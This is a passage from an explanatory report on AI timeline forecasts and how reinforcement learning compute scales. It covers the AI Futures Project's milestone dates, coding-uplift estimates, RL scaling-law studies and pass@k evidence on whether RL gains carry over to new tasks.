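The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The original version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizons to the task length such an AI should manage, and used the effective compute at that point as the threshold.

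From then on, AI progress in the simulation speeds up further AI progress. AI that writes code lets a company run more experiments, and AI with better research taste (judgement about which experiments to run and what they mean) makes each experiment more useful. Both raise software efficiency, though the supply of compute for experiments limits how much. In most of the simulations, software contributes more of the progress towards AGI than bigger training runs do.

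Like Davidson's model, this one treats RL only as part of effective compute. A shortage of good RL tasks can't slow progress in either model, in this one because it assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of this model's creators, manually moves his own forecast later to allow for such a shortage.

Some errors in counting RL compute don't affect a forecast that starts from observed trends. Even if the training total leaves out RL compute, the time horizons still reflect RL's effect on the models. But the trend can't show how long RL will keep contributing, so a forecaster who thinks RL gave a temporary boost has to enter a slower growth rate than the recent data suggest.

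Another weakness of time horizons is that nobody knows which one corresponds to an Automated Coder. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his guess of the required horizon from three years to one, at 80 per cent reliability, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), added two other trends, company revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers).

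The forecasters prefer coding uplift. They assume that the gain (uplift minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives a date of May 2028, but the date depends heavily on current uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study estimated uplift at 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. If the other two numbers stay the same, an uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

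For the revenue method, the AI Futures Project uses a tenfold rise in revenue for every 15 points on Epoch's capability index, and guesses how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. All three methods gave similar dates. The group finds this somewhat encouraging but admits that its members may have unconsciously chosen inputs that fit their existing views.

The August version also displays the capability index by default instead of effective compute, in part because the group says that treating training compute as a single number that determines ability "seems increasingly fraught". In the underlying model, the index still rises by a fixed number of points for each order of magnitude of effective compute, so the change is partly a relabelling.

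METR built a much smaller version of the model and reached broadly similar conclusions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) names two main uncertainties: how to measure algorithmic progress, and how effective compute translates into the share of real work AI can do. Its range for the gain in software efficiency by 2035 runs from a thousandfold to a hundred-millionfold. This spread of five orders of magnitude is larger than almost any estimate of RL's effect on the FLOP requirement.

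### How the dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates earlier with each update in 2026. Its November update focuses on two later milestones. A company would choose a Superhuman AI Researcher over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches or beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, so it is the closest of the three milestones to transformative AI.

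| Forecast made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 (all the forecasters) |
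| November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 |

The forecasts since August assume that nobody deliberately slows development. They are also very uncertain. Lifland's 80 per cent interval in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

The main reason for November's change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers from it that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that much acceleration by November. In the simulations that match this acceleration, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The forecasters haven't settled why their model was so far off.

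Tadepalli makes two good objections to these dates. First, METR studied the automation of AI research, so its findings don't show that a superhuman AI researcher would soon become expert at everything else. The data needed for other fields might take much longer to collect. Second, the reported size of the speed-up is doubtful. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI multiplied their productivity by as much as 12. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using the latest AI rather than GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or 40 per cent of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a multiple of only about 1.3. The two companies may differ, but people are probably better at judging a trade like OpenAI's than at estimating their own productivity gain.

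### Counting all the compute

Giving up on a single-run requirement doesn't mean giving up on compute. Experiments, rollouts, synthetic data, AI research agents and long reasoning all run on the same chips, and a company that uses more for one has less for the others. A forecaster can therefore keep comparing a requirement with the supply, and widen both to cover everything that goes into developing a system:

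total compute = final run + experiments + data generation + AI research agents

The final run includes pretraining and RL, and the experiments include failed and abandoned runs. The total excludes compute for serving customers, but forecasters have to state how much compute the finished system may use per task.

Counting all R&D compute, instead of only the final training run, changes the forecast date only if the final run's share of that compute changes. If final runs always take a tenth of R&D compute, the requirement and the supply are both ten times larger and the date stays the same. If their share falls from 10 to 5 per cent, a forecaster who assumed a constant share will expect a final run twice as large as the real one. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, that error makes the forecast about 0.3 years too early, before allowing for any benefit from the additional research.

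Experiments produce better algorithms, which effective compute already includes as a multiplier. A forecaster who adds experiment compute to training compute and also assumes that efficiency improves threefold a year counts the same research twice. The AI Futures Model avoids this by treating experiment compute as an input to software progress instead of adding it to training compute.

FLOP in different categories aren't interchangeable either. By Greenblatt's formula, ten times the experiment compute makes software progress about 2.8 times as fast, which is quite different from a training run ten times as large. Experimental results also remain useful for years and spread to other companies. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. It is unclear how much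 of the leading companies' research should count toward a total for MiniMax or Z.ai.

There is no obvious yardstick for total R&D compute. Cotra's lifetime anchor resembles a final training run, since it counts what one brain computes while it learns. The evolution anchor is closer to an R&D total because it includes all the failed designs, but at 10⁴¹ FLOP it is far too large to be of much use in forecasting the next decade. A forecaster would have to calibrate the total on companies' records, and so far these consist of three estimates in dollars, from 2024 and 2025.

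Better data on compute use may become available. Denain and Wu expect the stock market listings of OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic to reveal more about compute spending. Anthropic also plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor measures such as its compute allocation. The most useful data would be separate FLOP figures for pretraining, RL, experiments and data generation over several years. Forecasters could then see whether the final training run's share of compute is falling and whether progress speeds up as it falls.

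## How performance grows with reinforcement learning compute

A forecaster who knows how many FLOP a developer used for RL still needs to know how much that compute improved the model. For pretraining, forecasters can estimate this from scaling laws. For RL on language models, they had little more than OpenAI's charts, and Ord drew straight lines through those. In late 2025, several groups began fitting scaling laws to their own RL runs. These laws predict performance well over short extrapolations, but the groups fit different curves, and the choice of curve largely determines whether performance seems to level off as RL compute grows.

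### An S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report more than 400,000 chip-hours of experiments at Meta, on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems with checkable answers. The researchers held back 1,000 problems, and after every 100 training steps the model attempted each of these 16 times. The average pass rate followed

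R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where C is RL compute in chip-hours and R₀ is the pass rate before RL. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach if training went on forever. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. The exponent B sets how steep the climb is. If B is 1.7, going from 10 to 90 per cent of the total gain takes about 13 times as much compute, and if B is 1 it takes 81 times as much.

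On a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, the fitted curve is S-shaped, with a slow start, a steep middle and a plateau. The fits exclude roughly the first 1,500 chip-hours, about one pass through the problems in most runs, because the pass rate rises quickly during that period and doesn't follow the curve.

The team combined the best methods it found into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested whether early results predicted later ones. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model with 17 billion active parameters, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 chip-hours matched the results up to 45,000. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings that differed by at most 1.5 points, so the team treats differences under 2 points as noise.

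These predictions are good, but they extend only two to three times as far as the data used to fit them. The runs were also small by current standards. The longest had 7,400 steps and took about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP if each step used 2,048 rollouts of the maximum length, which is less than DeepSeek probably used for R1. A developer that splits 10²⁶ FLOP equally between pretraining and RL would use about 3,000 times as much RL compute as that longest run.

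### Raising the ceiling or only the speed

Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, and others only helped the model reach it sooner. One of the largest effects came from numerical precision. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is sensitive to this mismatch because it uses the ratio of those probabilities. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit arithmetic reduced the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Replacing the loss, the formula that turns rewards into adjustments to the model, also raised the ceiling substantially.

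Larger models, longer rollouts and larger batches had higher ceilings too.

| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint (chip-hours) | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| With rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| With 2,048 rollouts per step instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |
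| Trained on maths and code, tested on code | 61.5% | 1,675 | 1.09 |

Longer rollouts and larger batches each raised the ceiling by 3.5 points but more than quadrupled the compute needed to reach the midpoint. A developer comparing methods with little compute would have rejected both. Scout, by contrast, surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth as much RL compute.

Other choices mostly affected speed. They include how to average the loss over rollouts, how to rescale rewards, whether to penalise long answers, and how to keep chips busy while rollouts finish. Khatri and colleagues also list problem selection among these choices, but in their own test the ceiling rose when they dropped problems the model already solved at least 90 per cent of the time. When they removed components from the final recipe one at a time, nearly every version reached about the same ceiling, even the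 one without the precision fix. A method's effect on the ceiling therefore depends on what else is in the recipe.

The ceiling is also specific to one model and one set of problems. In these experiments, adding compute meant repeating the same set of roughly 52,000 training problems, about 18 times in the longest run if each problem got 16 rollouts per step. The plateau at 64.5 per cent may be partly due to the model having learned what it could from those problems. A developer who added new problems would get a different curve of performance against compute.

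### A straight line through the middle

The middle of an S-curve looks straight, so it is easy to misread. For illustration, a model with an assumed starting pass rate of 30 per cent might follow a curve with the constants of the run with 2,048 rollouts per step. If a developer measured the pass rate at 5,000 and 20,000 chip-hours and drew a straight line through the two points, with compute on a logarithmic axis, the line would rise by 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

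| Chip-hours | Pass rate on the S-curve | Pass rate on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 46.0% | 46.3% |
| 20,000 | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| 50,000 | 62.1% | 67.4% |
| 100,000 | 63.7% | 76.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 64.5% | 106.8% |

At 10,000 chip-hours the line is off by only 0.3 points, too little to notice in noisy data. It is almost 13 points too high at 100,000, and at a million it gives a pass rate above 100 per cent. A line fitted too early gives estimates that are too low. One drawn through the points at 1,500 and 3,000 chip-hours would give about 40 per cent at 20,000 instead of 55.

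*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the two curves on real training runs. Both explained more than 99 per cent of the variation on average, so a good fit is hardly any evidence about which curve is right. Forecasts for maths were reliable up to about twice the compute in the fitted data. They were less reliable for coding and planning, where training is noisier.

A power law, the curve usually fitted to pretraining, fails in a similar way. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run and got a ceiling of 100 per cent. When they left out the data before 5,000 chip-hours, the ceiling fell to 74 per cent. The S-curve gave a ceiling of 64.5 per cent both times, close to where the run levelled off.

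Ord's straight lines may not be the middle of one large S-curve. Even at 1.09, the lowest exponent in the table of runs, an S-curve makes four fifths of its gain while compute grows about 56-fold, whereas OpenAI's chart for o3 climbs over a ten-thousandfold range. OpenAI probably changed the problems, the method or the length of rollouts, and each change could have started a new curve with a higher ceiling. If so, the straight trend reflects how fast OpenAI raised the ceiling as well as how much compute it added, and it will last only as long as developers can keep raising the ceiling.

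### Pretraining and RL in one law

The S-curve holds the base model fixed, so a developer can't use it to decide how to divide compute between pretraining and RL. Testing many divisions on language models would be extremely expensive, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses chess instead.

In pretraining, models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters learned to predict the moves in human chess games, with four tokens per move. They then trained on examples of reasoning, in which the model writes out several possible continuations before it chooses a move. In the RL stage, the models solved chess puzzles and scored 1 only if every move was correct. This stage covered 36 combinations of pretraining length and model size (20, 50, 200 or 680 million parameters).

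The pass rate on puzzles of intermediate difficulty followed

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C_RL / 10²⁰)

where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the RL compute in FLOP. The first term, f(L), is the pass rate after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. The second adds or subtracts g for each factor of ten above or below that.

Pretraining helps through both terms. Lower loss raises the level, and the fitted constants give

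f(L) ≈ 0.03 + 130 × e^(−12.85 L)

so a model with a loss of 0.50 reaches about 24 per cent and one with a loss of 0.45 about 43 per cent. More pretraining data also makes RL itself more productive. Ten times as many pretraining tokens add about 1.7 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and a model ten times larger adds about another point. The level is much easier to predict than the slope.

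The runs on the 20-million-parameter models went far enough to estimate ceilings, which ranged from 12 to 47 per cent and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. Together with Scout's higher ceiling, this is decent evidence that a better base model raises both the starting point for RL and the limit on what it can achieve.

Shen and colleagues then used the law to score hypothetical runs with total budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP. The best share for RL rose with the budget, from about 20 per cent when the best model size was 50 million parameters to about 28 per cent when it was 680 million. Their real runs followed the same pattern, with the RL share of the best 20-million-parameter runs rising from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew. A weakly pretrained model rarely finds a correct solution, so a small budget is better spent on pretraining. As further pretraining brings smaller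 improvements, more of the budget should go to RL.

The predicted pass rate is nearly flat around the best split between pretraining and RL compute, so a developer who misses that split by a few percentage points loses little. The best split also depends on how success is measured. When models get 16 attempts at each puzzle and need to succeed only once, RL helps the larger ones very little, and extra pretraining is often the better use of compute.

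To see whether the pattern held outside chess, the team pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mostly mathematical text and applied RL to 14 checkpoints taken between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Lower loss was again associated with a higher pass rate after RL, and training on more tokens was associated with a steeper slope. These results support the form of the law for language models, but the team used only one model size, so they couldn't test the best RL share.

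### Extending the law to 10²⁵ FLOP

The best RL share for a frontier model can't be reliably extrapolated from the chess runs. In the pretraining runs, the best model size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.63, so going from 50 to 680 million parameters takes about 60 times the compute. The best RL share rises by 8 percentage points over that range, or about 4.4 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If the share is 28 per cent at 10²⁰ FLOP, a straight line puts it at about 50 per cent at 10²⁵, which happens to match the equal split in xAI's chart for Grok 4. The same line would give RL the whole budget, and pretraining nothing, at about 10³⁶ FLOP, which is Davidson's median requirement for AGI.

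The law can't support an extrapolation to 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest pretraining runs took 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the largest RL runs about 10²⁰, roughly five orders of magnitude less. The law's RL term is linear in the logarithm of RL compute and has no ceiling. Shen and colleagues chose this form because most of their runs were too short to show a plateau, and they warn against taking it as evidence that RL can improve a model without limit.

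Prediction errors grow even when extrapolating a short way. The researchers left out one model size at a time and predicted its results from the others. The typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the 680-million-parameter model, which is only 3.4 times the size of the next largest.

The constants are also specific to chess. Pretraining loss falls much faster with more data in chess than in language, with an exponent of 0.68 compared with about 0.28, so pretraining may reach diminishing returns at a quite different budget in language. The chess models used only 81 different tokens, their answers were at most 3,072 tokens long, and a program could check every move exactly. A developer training a model to run a research project has none of these advantages. The RL share may well also grow with budget in language models, but the percentages will probably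 differ.

### Larger models and more rollouts

The widest range of language-model sizes comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, who trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems. They tracked the failure rate, which is 1 minus the pass rate, and found that it fell as a power of compute:

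failure rate ∝ C^(−k)

If k is 0.1, for example, ten times the compute cuts a failure rate of 50 per cent to about 40, and another factor of ten cuts it to about 32. Larger models have a higher k, so they learn more from each FLOP, but the advantage levels off:

k = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

N₀ is the number of parameters at which a model's rate of learning, k, is half its maximum, K_max. Beyond 32 billion parameters, k rose only slightly. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was at first ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one, because each of its training steps uses less compute. The formula for k, with constants fitted to the smaller models, predicted the largest model's k well. It also fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, though with different constants.

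A power law in the failure rate has no ceiling below 100 per cent, so it conflicts with the ScaleRL S-curve in the long run. The two are compatible over the range that Tan and colleagues tested, where performance climbed steadily with no clear plateau. The S-curve seems the safer guide to longer training, because when Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to a run that levelled off at about 65 per cent, the fit gave a ceiling of 100 per cent.

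Tan and colleagues also varied how often the model saw each problem while keeping the total amount of training fixed. Repeating problems up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, but at 100 times the model overfitted: it got better at the training problems but worse at new ones. Developers can therefore get roughly an order of magnitude more training from a limited set of problems by repeating them.

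A plateau can also come from dividing RL compute badly. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 chip-hours to study how to divide a fixed number of rollouts. The total is

rollouts = problems per step × rollouts per problem × steps

In one study, the best number of rollouts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. Runs with few rollouts improved quickly and then stalled, while runs with many kept improving. On problems that the base model solved 30 to 60 per cent of the time, the best number rose to 512.

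Probability explains part of this. If a model solves the divisor problem once in 100 attempts, eight rollouts contain at least one success only 8 per cent of the time, and 128 rollouts do so 72 per cent of the time. More rollouts also keep training from improving performance on some problems at the expense of others. But the best number of rollouts was lower on problems the base model almost never solved. Most of the extra rollouts on those problems also failed, and the model gained more from extra training steps on the few it had begun to solve.

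The number of training problems also affected performance. With 6,000 problems, performance kept improving up to 512 rollouts per problem, but with 500 problems, it peaked at 256 rollouts and then got worse. This is some of the most direct evidence that RL performance can plateau because there are too few problems, rather than because the model has reached its limit.

Khatri and colleagues found that the number of rollouts per problem hardly mattered, but they tested only 8 to 32 and used fewer problems per step whenever they increased the number of rollouts. Cheng and colleagues later tested up to 2,048 rollouts per problem.

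Total RL compute does not fully describe a run. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, compared small models trained with similar FLOP totals but different divisions between generating rollouts, updating the model and running a grader. When a simple rule scored the answers, the runs with the highest training reward spent about 72 per cent of their compute on updates. When a second model graded the reasoning, they spent about 44 per cent, because the grader used part of the budget. On separate maths tests, however, the best runs under each kind of reward differed by less than 2 points over 500 questions, which is within sampling error. The study therefore supports the claim that runs with similar FLOP totals can differ in important ways more strongly than it supports any particular split.

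### Prediction over longer distances

The longest successful extrapolation comes from outside language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues trained agents from scratch on two games, Starpilot and Craftax. They fitted scaling laws to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP and checked them at 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Raw game scores were hard to predict, especially in Craftax, so the team converted them into Elo ratings, which are used in chess. They did this by counting how often one agent outscored another on the same levels. Elo rose by 220 to 240 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The prediction for 10¹⁹ FLOP, extrapolated over two orders of magnitude, was quite accurate. It was about 80 points too high in both games, which is equivalent to overestimating compute by a factor of about 2.2.

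Elo makes this accuracy possible, but it only compares agents with each other. An agent that gains 240 points beats its predecessor about four times out of five, but the rating doesn't show whether it can finish the game. A smooth relative scale, whether Elo or a capability index, is therefore only partly useful to forecasters of transformative AI, who also need to know when a model can do a job.

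Although the overall trends were smooth, one stretch was irregular. In Craftax, a larger model performed better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. Around the middle budget, the agents were switching from fighting enemies to finding the entrance to a dungeon. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this let the smaller model reuse its capacity for the new skill. They doubt that one scaling law can hold for every environment. If they are right, a law fitted to maths problems might not hold for software projects or laboratory work.

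The table gives the longest extrapolation that each group checked.

| Study | Setting | Shape of the law | Longest extrapolation checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | Maths, two language models | S-curve with a ceiling | 2.8 times the compute |
| Tan and colleagues | Maths, 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | Power law in the failure rate | 2.3 times the model size |
| Shen and colleagues | Chess, 20 to 680 million parameters | Straight line, set by pretraining | 3.4 times the model size |
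| *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* | Maths, coding and planning | S-curve and straight line | About twice the compute |
| Zheng and colleagues | Two games, trained from scratch | Straight line in Elo | 100 times the compute |

The studies use different formulas but agree on the main patterns. With a stable method and a fixed set of tasks, performance usually improves smoothly enough for a developer to predict the second half of a run from the first. Better or larger base models generally gain more from RL. On a fixed set of problems, each tenfold increase in compute eventually brings a smaller improvement, and the formulas' constants vary with the model, method and task. No one has published a scaling law for RL on language models that holds over nearly as wide a range of compute as pretraining laws, which are dependable over many orders of magnitude.

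### Adding, multiplying or capping

A forecaster can put RL compute into a model in three ways, and each is right for a different part of the calculation.

Adding RL FLOP to pretraining FLOP gives the total compute a developer has to supply. But the sum predicts ability poorly, because it treats the two kinds of compute as interchangeable. A run that uses all its compute for RL, for example, has no base model to improve. The sum measures progress only if developers stay near the best split between the two. The chess results suggest that small deviations from that split do little harm.

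For ability, a multiplier is closer to the evidence, since better pretraining raises both the level a model reaches and, in the joint law, its gain from further RL. The multiplier can't be a constant, though, because the gains level off. A forecaster could write

effective compute = pretraining compute × M^s

where M is how much extra pretraining the full gain from RL is worth, and s is the fraction of that gain the developer has achieved, taken from the S-curve. Suppose M is 100, which lies within the range estimated for o3, and the exponent B is 1.7. At the midpoint of the curve RL is worth a tenfold increase in pretraining. Ten times as much RL compute raises that to 91-fold. A further tenfold increase raises it only to about 100-fold, so a developer at that stage should spend the compute on something else.

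The performance RL can reach is therefore capped for a given base model, method and set of tasks, but better pretraining, longer rollouts and better training methods all raised the cap in these experiments. A larger set of problems also delayed the point at which training stalled. Forecasters will underestimate RL if they treat today's cap as permanent, but extending today's slope will lead them to overestimate it because that ignores the cap.

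The forecast date depends more on how fast the performance ceiling rises than on how RL compute is counted in the total. Adding RL compute equal to pretraining compute only doubles the total, whereas M could change by a factor of ten or more. No one has published a law for how the ceiling rises with the number and variety of training tasks, and Khatri and colleagues leave a law covering training data, model size and pretraining compute to future work. Until someone fits such a law to large language models, M should have its own wide probability distribution.

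## Whether reinforcement learning gains carry over to tasks outside training

Researchers fitted these scaling laws mostly by testing models on the kind of problem the models had trained on. A transformative system would have to do thousands of kinds of work, and developers will build training tasks for only some of them. One large run may be enough if models learn general skills from RL, but if they learn one kind of task at a time, as Ord suspects, the compute requirement grows with the number of tasks.

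### One run or a thousand

Suppose the system has to do n kinds of work, and learning one of them takes R FLOP of RL on top of P FLOP of pretraining. Let t be the share of that RL that carries over to each of the other kinds. Then

Training FLOP = P + R × [1 + (n − 1) × (1 − t)]

The total is P + R if all the gains carry over (t = 1) and P + nR if none do (t = 0). The table assumes 1,000 kinds of work (n), 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each for P and R, and effective compute that grows twelvefold a year.

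| Share that carries over | Training FLOP | Relative to full carry-over | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10²⁶ | 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 6 × 10²⁶ | 6 times | 0.7 |
| 90% | 5 × 10²⁷ | 51 times | 1.6 |
| 0% | 5 × 10²⁸ | 500 times | 2.5 |

Even with 90 per cent carry-over, the requirement is about 50 times higher than with full carry-over. The increase is smaller if each kind of work needs little RL. If R is 10²⁴ FLOP, the total rises only 21-fold with no carry-over.

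A single value of t is a simplification, since training in one programming language surely helps more with another than with nursing. Nobody has measured t, because transfer studies report test scores rather than compute saved.

### Many attempts at the same problem

RL may carry over poorly because it adds nothing new and only makes a model do more often what it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p each time,

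pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 2 per cent of attempts, so its pass@1 is 2 per cent and its pass@128 is 92 per cent. After RL, it solves one problem on 80 per cent of attempts and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises to 40 per cent, but its pass@128 falls to 50 per cent.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RL on maths. The RL versions solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts on every maths benchmark. On one, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems at 128 attempts. When Yue and colleagues ran RL themselves, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within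 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard problems and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of the problems. Programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern. Distillation, by contrast, widened the range of problems a model could solve.

If this holds generally, pretraining or a teacher model has to supply every ability, and a forecaster can't count on RL to replace a larger base model. But the study tested models of up to 32 billion parameters and left open whether much more RL would change the result.

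### Longer training

Researchers at Nvidia answered that longer training could enable a model to solve problems its base model could not. Their method, ProRL, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on maths, code, science and logic puzzles. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the range of problems the model could solve kept widening on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks but plateaued on others.

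The model's average scores levelled off after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training from that point with 512 rollouts per problem instead of 16. The maths score rose from 61.7 to 63.0 and the code score from 52.0 to 54.2, while continuing with 16 rollouts left maths at 62.0. The plateau was therefore partly due to the method, but 174 hours of training on 64 H100 chips raised the maths score by only 1.3 points.

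In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including several of ProRL's developers, then checked which problems a later version of the ProRL model had gained and lost relative to its base. They allowed up to 8,192 attempts on maths problems and up to 16,384 on some puzzles. Of 3,404 questions, both models solved 2,388 at least once, the RL model alone solved 48, and the base alone solved 175. Only 9 of the 48 gains were in maths.

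This test put ProRL at a disadvantage because ProRL's "base" model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Some of what R1 learned from RL therefore counted as the base model's own ability.

Counting solvable problems also understates the value of reliability. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, RL raised the base model's success rate on a single attempt from 12 to 96 per cent, although both the base and RL models reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. If a job required solving ten such puzzles in a row, the base model would complete it about once in 1.6 billion attempts and the RL model about two times in three. RL added nothing on the single puzzle by Wu and colleagues' measure, but it would make the ten-puzzle job possible in practice. For long tasks, whether RL adds an ability or draws out an existing one therefore matters less than the dispute suggests.

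### Problems just out of reach

The two sides may have been testing problems of different difficulty. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (a different Yue) controlled all of their models' training data in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on invented arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve, then applied RL to problems of different difficulty.

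On stories within the pretraining range, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as in the 2025 study of real models. RL on stories with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on harder stories by up to 42 points. Training on much harder problems didn't produce these gains.

The same team tested whether skills carried over to a new setting, such as from a zoo to a school. RL failed to transfer the skills when the new setting made up 0.1 per cent or less of the pretraining data. When it made up 1 per cent, all of it very simple problems, RL extended the skills to much harder problems and raised pass@128 by up to 60 points.

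It isn't clear how this threshold applies to a frontier model. If each kind of work needed 1 per cent of the pretraining data, 1,000 kinds would need ten times as much data as the whole collection contains. If each instead needed a fixed number of tokens, about 100 million in this experiment, ordinary web text could cover many fields.

When a model fails every rollout on a problem, training on a few worked solutions can help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models in three rounds. In each round they picked 20 problems near or beyond the model's limit, trained the model on a teacher's solutions, and then ran RL. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain isn't due to RL alone, but the method needed very few solutions.

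RL may also have more room to improve models on tasks that require them to act. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions took two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. Given 64 attempts, the base model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the RL model solved 81. The RL model solved five that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, a difference that could easily be chance. The training did not improve performance on maths, which it left out, and both models solved 84 maths questions.

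### How little reinforcement learning changes

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced most of the gain from RL to a small share of the tokens a model writes. They ran a 4-billion-parameter base model alongside its RL-trained version on 120 competition problems. The base model wrote the text, but where the two models preferred different next tokens, about 4 per cent of the time, they used the RL model's choice. This raised the base model's pass@1 from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, against 19.3 per cent for the RL model, which is about 90 per cent of the gain.

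Making the base model start with the word "Alright", as the RL model always did, raised its score to 13.2 per cent. But most of the gain came from later choices, and simple rules such as inserting "Wait" didn't reproduce it. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5 per cent of problems and the RL model alone solved 61.4 per cent.

This mostly supports the view that RL draws out existing abilities, and it may help explain why early RL took so little compute. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also supports this view for short runs. One model got 29 school maths problems right only after RL, but its base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. In a separate run, though, 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, which the paper attributes to better reasoning rather than better formatting.

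### Combining skills

Real jobs combine skills, and 1,000 skills form almost 500,000 pairs. If RL had to teach each pair separately, the task-by-task case would require far more compute than the table shows.

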